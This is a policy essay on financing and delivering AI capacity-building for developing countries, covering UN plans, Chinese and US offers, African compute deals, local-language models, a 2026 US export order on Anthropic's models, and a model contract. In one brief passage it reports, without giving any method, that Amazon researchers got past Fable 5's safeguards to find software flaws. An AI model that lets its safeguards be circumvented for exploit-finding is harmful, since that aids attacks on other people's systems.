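The UN has the most developed plan for paying for AI capacity-building. In September 2024 its advisory body on AI proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", and governments asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to finance one. The UN responded with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

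The plan sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries usually have no AI strategy, few specialists and unreliable electricity and internet. Tier 1 countries run small pilot projects, tier 2 countries have national data centres and start-ups, tier 3 countries use AI widely, and tier 4 countries train large models themselves. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Each would get a national strategy and what the UN calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", consisting of basic compute, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models.

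The aim is modest, closer to operating AI and beginning to adapt it than to designing it. The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable. If the fund split its money equally among them, each would receive about $11 million to $33 million in total, less than Taiwan's first chip project cost in today's money. The fund would probably start with fewer countries and could give each one more.

The UN also suggests that technology companies donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions. The UN cites an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments impose that charge, whereas companies could decline to donate. The more credible options involve firmer commitments. Governments could sign legally binding pledges lasting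 10 to 20 years and sell bonds against them to raise money at once, as they have done for Gavi's vaccines. Other options are debt relief for countries that invest in AI skills, and grants paid only when a country reaches agreed milestones.

The UN has so far produced the plan but no fund. The UN's tracker for the request, *Objective 5.9*, marks the first milestone as completed because the Secretary-General submitted the report. According to the report, several earlier funding announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) cites Guterres's warning in January that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse". Foreign aid is also falling sharply. Private donors may move faster. In September the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's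 *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026).

Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, attended the Geneva Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres listed capacity as one of four priorities, alongside safety, human rights and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The co-chairs' summary, published on 8 September, called for "sustained investment" in poorer countries but did not tie it to safety commitments.

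The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third Dialogue. Governments are unlikely to agree on a bargain in two days, but the talks could show whether they want to negotiate one.

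The other large forum is a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. India hosted the 2026 summit in Delhi, the first in a developing country. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), it led to the New Delhi Declaration and showed growing international engagement. Summit declarations do not bind the governments that endorse them, so capacity-building promises made there depend on goodwill.

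### Competing offers from China and the United States

China has made capacity-building central to its AI diplomacy. In 2023 Xi Jinping launched an AI governance initiative that includes shared benefits as a principle and promises poorer countries infrastructure, products and services. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

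That is 1,000 places a year for roughly 130 developing countries, or about eight each. Xi's courses may be longer and more advanced than those in Huawei's far larger programmes in Africa, but his promise also specifies only the number of trainees. Participants in the Brookings meeting described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They noted that it had few African members and suggested that China had done more to build other countries' abilities by releasing open models. This is a reasonable judgement of an organisation only a few months old, though WAICO's founding agreement gives China a standing forum where it could offer more.

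The United States now promotes exports more than training. In 2024 the previous administration pledged $100 million for capacity-building and wider access to AI in developing countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for groups of American companies to offer other countries complete packages of chips, models and applications. Buyers of these packages may well gain useful services, but mainly as customers.

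The State Department also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries cooperating on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. At its June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunities. The department has since offered three grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and related goods, starting with Panama's ports. The system could make trade easier but would teach few people in Panama about AI. Many members want to know whether they can count on American frontier models after the controls on Anthropic.

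Poorer countries can work with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed WAICO's founding agreement three weeks later. Cameroon, another WAICO founder, runs its civil-service model on an American IBM mainframe.

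## What AI access and training deals have delivered so far

Companies and governments have been signing AI deals since well before the UN talks began, many of them in Africa. Each deal offers some mix of data centres, computing time and training. The oldest one covered here dates from 2024, so some deadlines could already have been missed, but people have had little time to learn new skills.

The scale of capability needs adjusting for AI because producing, the second level for phones or vaccines, has no real counterpart. Anyone who has a model can copy it for almost nothing. At the lowest level for AI, people in the host country use a model through an app or a paid connection to a company's computers. At the second, the host runs a model on machines inside the country. At the third, it adapts the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training on new examples,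 such as text in a local language. At the top, it trains a model from scratch.

### Kenya's billion-dollar data centre

In May 2024, as President William Ruto began a state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 announced what G42 called the largest private digital investment in Kenya's history. G42 would arrange an initial $1 billion and, with partners, build a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. Microsoft would sell its Azure cloud service across East Africa from there.

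The companies also offered digital and AI courses to all government employees and cybersecurity training to more than 2,000 people a year. They promised a laboratory in Nairobi where start-ups could develop services using Microsoft's tools. G42 had already begun training an open-source model in Swahili and English at data centres in the United States.

For its part, Kenya's government promised to use the new data centre for public services and adopt a "cloud-first" policy, encouraging its agencies and state companies to move their data to the cloud. This would make Kenya a large customer as well as the host.

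Two years later, the companies had not started building. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) said in May that the project was unlikely to go ahead. Ruto blamed a lack of electricity, saying the site would need a third of the country's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts. But $1 billion would pay for only a small part of a 1,000-megawatt AI data centre, so he was presumably describing later phases. He was also seeking support for a plan to raise $38 billion for power stations and other large projects, and the data centre was a useful example.

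Money better explains the delay to the first phase. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the companies wanted the government to guarantee payments for the centre's capacity, and that the government could not do so. Officials told Semafor that the Treasury had refused to approve the funding. The vaccine makers also needed assured purchases, but a government that bought their vaccines kept a local factory open. Kenya would have guaranteed the income of a data centre that foreign companies designed and operated, so the Treasury had good reason to hesitate.

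The companies said the cloud service would start within 24 months of signing "the definitive agreements", but in Washington they signed only a letter of intent. The deadline therefore moved back for as long as the final contracts remained unsigned, which made the pledge hard to break.

John Tanui, a former Huawei manager, went on to run Kenya's planned technology city and is now the senior civil servant at the information ministry. He said the plans had "not failed or withdrawn" but that their scale "still requires some structuring" (PC Gamer, *We would need to shut off power for half the country*). *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Microsoft put a specialist in government relations in charge of its East African operation. The article's headline called the Kenyan data centre the company's most stalled African project.

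The training depended less on the building, but it may have lost its teachers. The Nairobi laboratory was to draw its mentors from Microsoft's Africa Development Centre, which had 500 employees in the city in 2024. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* that the centre's staff learned of the closure on 12 October 2026. If the engineers find jobs at Kenyan companies, the closure could spread their skills, as departures from Huawei did. They could also leave the country.

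Kenya may get much of the computing anyway. Nxtra, part of the mobile operator Airtel Africa, began building a 44-megawatt data centre near Nairobi in September 2025. Microsoft is still investing in Africa, and in April 2026 it announced $329 million for South Africa, where it already has data centres and customers.

### Cassava's chips in Cape Town

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean Strive Masiyiwa, has delivered much more than the Kenyan project. In 2025 it said it might invest up to $720 million in data centres using equipment from Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips. TechCentral reported that South Africa would come first, with 3,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) by June, followed by Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco.

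The Cape Town site was about a year late. In May 2026 Cassava's South African chief executive, Ziaad Suleman, told ITWeb it would take another four to six weeks to bring in the remaining services. He described 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs across the continent as an "aspiration". Six months earlier, Masiyiwa had said that Cassava had already bought 12,000, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. Both statements could be true if Cassava had reserved chips it had not yet paid for.

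We can check the size of the Cape Town system because Cassava entered it for TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It came 36th in June 2026, with 285,696 processor cores. A server of this type has two 48-core processors and eight Nvidia H200 chips, and the ranking counts each chip as 132 cores. One server therefore has:

(2 × 48) + (8 × 132) = 1,152 cores.

Dividing 285,696 by 1,152 gives 248 servers, which hold 1,984 GPUs. This is close to the 2,000 that Cassava executive Boyd Chislett cited in November (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). Cassava has therefore installed about two-thirds of the chips it promised for South Africa. In September, Cassava and Vodafone Egypt opened a second service in Egypt, which rents GPUs to government bodies and businesses (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's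 First AI Factory*).

Cassava owns the Cape Town system and decides who uses it, though Google and Nvidia are among its shareholders. Most users rent computing time. Cassava also agreed to provide some to charities that the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) funds in eight African countries. In October 2026 it began offering Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models on its own machines, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*. Customers can fine-tune the models.

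Cassava's engineers have therefore learned to run models locally, and its customers can adapt them. Those models would also keep working during an interruption like the one that US export controls on Anthropic's models caused in June 2026.

Demand has been strong so far. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Cape Town site is running at full capacity and that Cassava is looking for up to $1 billion, mostly for more Nvidia chips. African vaccine factories, by contrast, have lacked orders. Full capacity is little evidence of who is learning, however, since a bank running a customer-service chatbot and a laboratory training a Hausa model can fill the same chips.

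Many African developers cannot afford to rent GPUs. Zindi, an online platform where African data scientists compete to solve problems, found that 95 per cent of its members work on laptops without GPUs or use Google's Colab cloud service. The AISCA Foundation, which works with Cassava, has promised compute grants to 25,000 innovators, according to tech.africa's *AISCA Foundation launches in Kigali to back African AI with compute grants*. If the foundation spread all 2,000 Cape Town GPUs evenly among 25,000 people, each would have one for less than two hours a day, and Cassava would have no GPU time left to sell.

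Chislett said that Africa needs more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run 40,000 GPUs. At that rate the Cape Town system uses about 5 megawatts, which many African grids could supply. Ruto described a site needing 1,000 megawatts. Smaller sites are easier to finish, but they are also easier for the market to provide without a pledge. Dell and the South African company Altron had both launched similar services with Nvidia in South Africa before Cassava's was fully running. Cassava's promise would add more if it brought chips to Nigeria or Kenya, where it has data centres but has not opened an AI site.

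### Computing time from the G7

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development lends start-ups computers that already exist, so it had much less to build. Italy and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) run it from Rome, with the endorsement of the G7 group of rich countries. According to UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025), the hub's partners include 14 African countries, and its first compute programme was to last six months. Marcos Neto, a UN official, said at the launch that the hub aimed to help Africans create their own solutions, not just train people on existing tools.

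The programme had room for 20 ventures that already had a market and 100 at an earlier stage, according to NextBillion's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application*. More than 300 applied, as The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution* reported. The hub ended up supporting 130, and by February 2026 it had announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for them, according to AI Hub for Sustainable Development's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Divided equally, the total comes to:

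1,500,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 11,500 GPU-hours each.

The hub's average allocation per start-up would keep eight chips busy for two months, which is plenty for fine-tuning an existing model but far too little to train a large one. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about twenty times what the hub gave all 130 start-ups combined.

The hub kept its main promise, and some of the start-ups have benefited. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) reports that Crane AI Labs used Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, to process Luganda, one of Uganda's main languages. DeepLeaf, which detects crop diseases, found an Italian agricultural institute to test its models. Another start-up, Chestify, has used AI to help screen nearly 50,000 patients' chest X-rays.

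The hub cannot take credit for all of this, because it set out to support ventures that already had working products and turned away more than half the applicants. Chestify might have screened most of those patients without Leonardo. A fair test would compare the chosen start-ups, a year or two later, with similar ones that only just missed a place. The hub has the application records needed for this.

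The suppliers kept control of the computers. Cineca, the Italian research consortium that runs Leonardo, provided computing time along with Amazon and Microsoft, and the six-month programme was due to end in March 2026. Start-ups can keep the models they fine-tuned and the skills of the people who fine-tuned them, but they now have to pay for computing or win another grant. In June the hub announced seven partnerships between African and European companies, some of which might help.

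### A university cluster and China's training places

The African Compute Initiative aims to give African researchers computers of their own. Britain and Canada are paying for it as part of a £58 million programme on AI for development, and the University of Cape Town will house the machines. The initiative gives priority to university researchers, few of whom could afford to rent Cassava's chips for long, according to *Africa Compute Initiative*, a project summary by IDRC, Canada's development research agency. Participants at the first workshop argued for a system that engineers could install quickly and keep running, rather than a more complicated one, according to the University of Cape Town's *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*. That preference is sensible for a cluster whose users are still learning, but the participants were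 still discussing the design.

Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places less than five months ago, so it is too early to judge the results. Chinese open-weight models, which were released earlier and which no government had to negotiate for, have already produced results in Uganda.

The table puts the five arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | Offer | In late 2026 | Who controls the computers and who may use them | Training or support | Highest level it supports |
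|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 in Kenya (2024) | $1 billion initially, for a data centre and other projects | Data centre not started | Microsoft and G42 would run them for paying customers | Courses for all government staff, plus 2,000 people a year in cybersecurity | None from the data centre so far |
| Cassava and Nvidia (2025) | Up to $720 million, five countries | About 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town and a service in Egypt | Cassava, for customers and some charities | Compute grants through a foundation | Running and adapting models |
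| G7-endorsed AI Hub (2025) | 1.5 million GPU-hours | 130 start-ups supported | Cineca, Amazon and Microsoft, for chosen start-ups | Technical mentoring | Adapting models on foreign computers |
| African Compute Initiative | Part of a £58 million programme | Planning | University of Cape Town, for African researchers | Research access | Adapting and perhaps training models, once built |
| China's training places (2026) | 5,000 places over five years | Just announced | No computers included | The places themselves | Not specified |

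Two of the five deals have given users computing power, and neither has the most money attached. The AI Hub did so quickly by using existing machines. Cassava took longer, but its equipment remains in Africa.

### What trainees learned

Organisations that endorsed the Hamburg Declaration, a 2025 statement on using AI for development, report having trained more than 256,000 people in AI skills, according to BMZ Digital's *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs* (2026). Like Huawei's trainee counts, that total does not measure what people learned to do. The organisations also report open-source models for 61 African languages, a more useful figure because anyone can download a model and test how well it understands the language.

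Researchers have run randomised trials of AI access and teaching in Africa, but neither of the two described here tested any of the five arrangements. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme in Nigerian secondary schools, where students used Microsoft's Copilot in after-school English sessions for six weeks. On a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students who had not been offered a place, and 0.23 higher in English alone.

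Those are large gains for six weeks. But the other students got no extra classes, so part of the improvement may have come from the additional teaching time. The trial also tested students soon after the sessions, on whether they could use AI well, which is the lowest of the four levels.

Access without much teaching had more uneven results. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 Kenyan business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. Over five months, the adviser made no clear difference to average revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse.

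This is roughly what one would expect from Cohen and Levinthal's work, since people who already know more are better at judging which advice to take. That is a reason for caution about any deal that counts users as beneficiaries. A pledge to connect a million people to a model could widen the gap between more and less knowledgeable users unless someone also teaches them when to ignore its advice.

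### Models built without a supplier's pledge

Some groups in Africa and India have reached the top two levels without a government negotiating help from a supplier. Lelapa AI, a South African research company, says it has built AI despite delays and a lack of infrastructure. In 2024 it released InkubaLM, a model trained from scratch on Swahili, isiZulu, Yoruba, isiXhosa and Hausa, along with some English and French.

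InkubaLM has 0.4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while leading models have many times more. In Lelapa's own tests, it did about as well as much larger models at translation and answering questions in the African languages, and better than many of them at judging whether a text was positive or negative. It cannot replace a general assistant such as ChatGPT. But Lelapa's researchers collected the data and trained the model themselves, so they have reached the level of designing, though on a small scale.

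Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built its Sunflower models (2025) by adapting Qwen 3, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Sunbird continued the training on text in Ugandan languages, most of which have too few speakers to interest a large AI company. Its paper reports better comprehension than any other model in most of the country's languages. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, 80 times as many as InkubaLM, and Sunbird did not have to pay for the original training.

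Sunbird's result supports the view expressed at the Brookings meeting that China has helped other countries more through its open models than through its new AI organisation. Sunbird's staff could also use what they learned about collecting and cleaning Ugandan text with an American or European model.

Sarvam AI, an Indian company, has gone further. In 2025 it released Sarvam-M, which adapted an open-weight model from the French company Mistral to ten Indian languages. By early 2026 it had trained two models from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. It moved from adapting models to designing them in about a year, whereas the Hangzhou firm spent decades learning to make air separators. Software is quicker to change than an industrial plant, and Sarvam could hire from India's large pool of engineers.

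The Indian government also gave Sarvam the use of 4,096 Nvidia GPUs for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours if they ran all the time. That is twelve times what the AI Hub divided among 130 start-ups. India spent its own money and gave much of the computing to a few companies that had already shown they could build models, as Korea had done with the manufacturers of its telephone switch. Sarvam still trained its models on American chips, so it would depend on American export rules for the next generation.

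## Which lessons carry over to AI, and how a pledge could be checked

Sarvam's quick progress suggests that a host can build AI capability faster than it could build a chip plant or a vaccine factory. This holds for running and adapting models, but much less for training the most advanced ones. AI differs from the earlier technologies on most of the features that determined the outcomes in those cases, and the differences do not all help the host.

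### How AI compares with switches, vaccines and chips

AI goes out of date much faster than the technologies in earlier deals. Taiwan's engineers could learn from RCA's old process for several years, and flu vaccine makers have used eggs for decades. An AI model may lead for only a few months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) compares the American company's new model with older ones, including three successive versions of its Opus model. That makes it harder to build capability by teaching one company's product, because the course may be out of date before everyone has taken it. People who learn to collect data, adapt a model and test the result lose much less when models change, because each new model needs the same work.

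Suppliers also share AI more readily than they shared chip technology. RCA wanted a fee for an ageing process, and Micron sold Samsung a design without explaining it. Alibaba and Mistral let anyone download models that were close to their best at release. This makes capability much easier to gain, although a company that sells access only through its own computers has little reason to give away even its old models.

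Newcomers need less know-how in AI than in chipmaking, at least at first. After PSMC hands over its chip process, Tata's engineers will have to get every step working on their own machines, but a downloaded model works as soon as someone runs it. The host's engineers still have to learn which data to gather, how to train the model further without damaging its existing abilities, and how to judge the result. Sunbird learned this without a supplier's help. Training a leading model from scratch is far harder, and the companies that can do it guard their methods as closely as BioNTech and Moderna guarded theirs.

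The cost of computing depends on what the host wants to do. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the G7-endorsed AI Hub's average grant to a start-up was worth about $29,000, while training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would cost about $77.5 million. Starting out in AI is far cheaper than in chipmaking, where a company cannot adapt a process without a fab. Training the largest models is still very expensive, even for large countries. Brazil and India have already put hundreds of millions of dollars into national computing, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

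Local languages give newcomers a niche in AI, much as small towns did for Huawei and ZTE in telecoms. Fujitsu would have had to develop a cheaper switch to compete in those towns, but a general AI model may get better at Luganda just because its next version trains on more text. A local AI company can therefore lose its niche more easily than Huawei or ZTE could, although it can also enter one more easily.

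Buyers matter as much for AI as they did for vaccines. An idle model needs no eggs or sterile rooms, so a host country can maintain AI capability with fewer orders than a vaccine factory needs, but the engineers may still leave if nobody pays them. Finding the first customer may be harder than it was for telephone switches, because a ministry can already buy a cheap subscription to a foreign AI service. A government that wants local capability may have to choose local suppliers deliberately, as Korea Telecom did.

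### Access that can stop in an afternoon

A country that bought a telephone switch kept it even if relations with the supplier broke down. But access to AI usually means connecting to a computer in another country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the leading American models generally run on servers in the United States, so foreign customers use them without possessing them. A supplier or its government can therefore cut off access without having to take anything back.

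On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an American government order barring all foreign nationals from two versions of an AI model it had released three days earlier, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

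American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of them that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to widen access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

Some of the reaction overstated the immediate loss. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Yet Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Despite the limited loss, India, Anthropic's second-largest market, began debating a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year for its own AI, according to The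 Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

Hosts have more reason to worry about how hard the order was to foresee. A government that studied American export law in May would have concluded that its access was safe. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. It also calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country, unprecedented.

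The cause is also disputed. Anthropic says the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that others blame Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. If they are right, the American government was objecting to a transfer abroad, which is what a capacity-building pledge promises.

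TechCentral's *After Anthropic ban, US battles 'kill switch' backlash* (2026) reported in July that American diplomats had been told to counter claims that Washington can switch off AI models overnight. A published rule would make the diplomats more convincing. The administration has written a framework for handling new models but has kept it secret, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders do not know whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

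Delays are a related risk. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the US government's request, and got approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A host might lose little from a twelve-day wait, but it has no assurance that the next one will be as short.

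Caribou's *The off switch problem* describes this risk as a third divide between rich and poor countries, after the cost of AI and access to the infrastructure to run it. A country can pay for a service, build it into its clinics, train the staff and still lose it because of a decision made elsewhere.

### What open-weight models change

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that a developer loses control of an open-weight model after releasing it. The American framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), though officials are still arguing separately over the use of Chinese ones. In the same week that Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with a licence that lets anyone use and change it, according to Kew's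 developer blog post *Fable disappeared overnight*. An order like the one in June would not have affected a hospital running GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

Anyone with skill and some compute can adapt an open-weight model. But open weights don't give a host country top-level capability, because companies keep models like Mythos 5 to themselves and seldom publish all the data and methods behind the models they release. ICTworks, a site on technology and development, argues that Africa can realistically own the work of running models, which increases with every user. But it notes that Lelapa still rents its GPUs overseas, and that chips, base models and security fixes come from abroad.

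In its view, owning a model replaces the risk of losing a service with the risk of missing the next advance. For most hosts that is worthwhile, because a tax office can work with last year's model but can't work without one. It still depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their models, and no pledge obliges Alibaba to release its next model as freely as the one Sunbird adapted.

### When a transfer promise conflicts with safety

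Some AI capabilities are dangerous to spread. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. That ability could help a hospital repair its systems or a criminal break into them. Anyone writing a pledge has to decide whether the transfer or the safety rule takes priority when they conflict.

Supporters of conditional access can argue that a supplier will offer more if it can stop misuse, because it might otherwise keep its strongest models at home. Dennis and colleagues suggest that conditions could also give countries a reason to follow safety rules. That would work only if the supplier can cut off a country that breaks them.

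The incentive also works only if a country that follows the rules keeps its access, and the June order gave hosts no such assurance. Foreign users lost Fable 5 regardless of what they or their governments had done.

Withholding a model may also achieve little if similar ones are available elsewhere. Anthropic tested the case behind the June order and reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that experts expected other companies, some of them Chinese, to match Mythos soon. A foreign hospital that was denied a model could then face attackers using an equally capable one.

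The way officials choose who gets access is another problem. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an Indian policy newsletter piece, that the American government helps pick the "trusted partners" who get new models early and uses a classified test to decide which models the framework covers. A foreign ministry cannot work towards becoming a trusted partner if nobody tells it the criteria.

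These objections are stronger against secret and unpredictable conditions than against conditions in general. The conflict is also limited to some kinds of help. Engineers taught to adapt published models could use the same methods to remove safeguards, but the training adds little danger because the models and methods are already public. Giving a government unrestricted use of Mythos 5 could add much more. A supplier could therefore promise the training outright, make access to its strongest models depend on published tests, and give notice before withdrawing access unless the danger is urgent. As open models improve, negotiators would have to review often which help should be conditional.

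### Rewriting a vague pledge

A supplier could keep a typical promise, such as "We will train 10,000 people and provide access to AI," with an online video and a free app. The version below applies the five features of a checkable promise to a deal between a cloud company and a host country. The company, country and figures are all invented.

1. The cloud company and its parent company both owe the following duties to the host's education ministry.
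2. By 31 December 2028 the company trains 10,000 people. It trains 300 of them as engineers for nine months, choosing them by lottery from 600 applicants who have passed an entry test.
3. By 30 June 2029 a university that both sides accept examines all 600. Each candidate adapts another company's open-weight model to a task in a local language, without help. At least 180 of the 300 engineers pass, and the university publishes the results.
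4. From 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030 the company provides 1 million GPU-hours a year, and a committee of local researchers decides who uses them.
5. If the company withdraws a model for any reason, including a government order, it moves users to its best remaining lawful model within 24 hours. It also keeps an open-weight substitute ready on machines in the host country, and both sides test the switch every six months.
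6. The company deposits $5 million with a development bank. The bank pays the ministry $25,000 for each pass short of 180 and the market price of any missing GPU-hours, up to the whole deposit. The company gets the rest back in July 2030.

| Clause | Cost to the supplier | Why it might refuse | What the host could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named companies | Legal fees | The parent takes on a risk for a small market | A limit on liability equal to the deposit |
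| Training | $4.7 million | Engineers may join competitors | Applicants who can already program |
| Exam | $0.3 million | It cannot count attendance as success | A say in choosing the examiner |
| GPU-hours | $7.5 million | Paying customers want the same chips | Cheap electricity and no import duty on chips |
| Fallback after withdrawal | $0.9 million | It cannot defy its own government | Acceptance of an older model |
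| Deposit | $1.2 million in lost interest | The host might cause the failure | Arbitration, and no payment if the host misses its own deadlines |

The total is about $14.6 million, roughly seventy times the $200,000 it would cost to give 10,000 people a $20 online course. Most of the extra money for training goes to the 300 engineers. At $15,000 each, they cost 23 times as much as the other 9,700 people combined, so a supplier that wants to announce a large number of trainees has a strong incentive to leave the engineers out.

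Comparing the two lottery groups shows what the training added. Suppose 200 of the 300 trained engineers pass, and so do 90 of the 300 applicants who lost the lottery. The company has met its target, but its training accounts for only about 110 of the passes. The remedy should still depend on the total of 200, because the company cannot control what the other applicants learn on their own. The ministry can use the estimate of 110 to decide whether to renew the deal.

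Companies would probably resist the fallback clause most, but it does not require them to break the law. Anthropic could have met the 24-hour deadline in June, because the order did not cover its other models. It now sends requests that Fable 5 blocks to the older Opus 4.8, so the switch is possible. The open-weight substitute covers cases where a government restricts every model a company sells.

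### What a small market can offer

A supplier that expects $9 million in profit from the host over three years will turn down a package costing $14.6 million. The host could instead ask for 60 engineers, 200,000 GPU-hours a year and a $1 million deposit, which would cut the cost to about $3.8 million if the other clauses stayed the same. Sixty engineers who can pass the exam would probably help the host more than thousands of people who have watched a video.

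The host could also negotiate together with its neighbours. El Kadi advises smaller countries to pool their demand, align their regulations and buy from several suppliers. Five countries like this one would bring the supplier $45 million in profit. If they jointly asked for twice the original package, the supplier would spend about $29 million on it and still be about $16 million ahead. Each country would get 120 engineers instead of 300. Common rules would cost the governments little and would save the supplier from seeking approval five times. The group could also divide its orders between an American and a Chinese company, so that one government's decision could not cut off everything.

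Pooling would require the five governments to agree where to put the machines, and four of them would then depend on the fifth. Any of them might also leave the group for a separate deal if a supplier offered it better terms.

The supplier's government might pay part of the cost. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the American AI export programme should serve foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Paying for the engineers and the exam would fit that argument, because few suppliers would offer them unprompted.

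In return, a small host could help with safety, for example by reporting any resale of advanced chips on its territory within 30 days. The contract should define this duty as exactly as the supplier's. If the ministry fails to report, the company could suspend access to its most capable models, but it would still owe the training and the GPU-hours.
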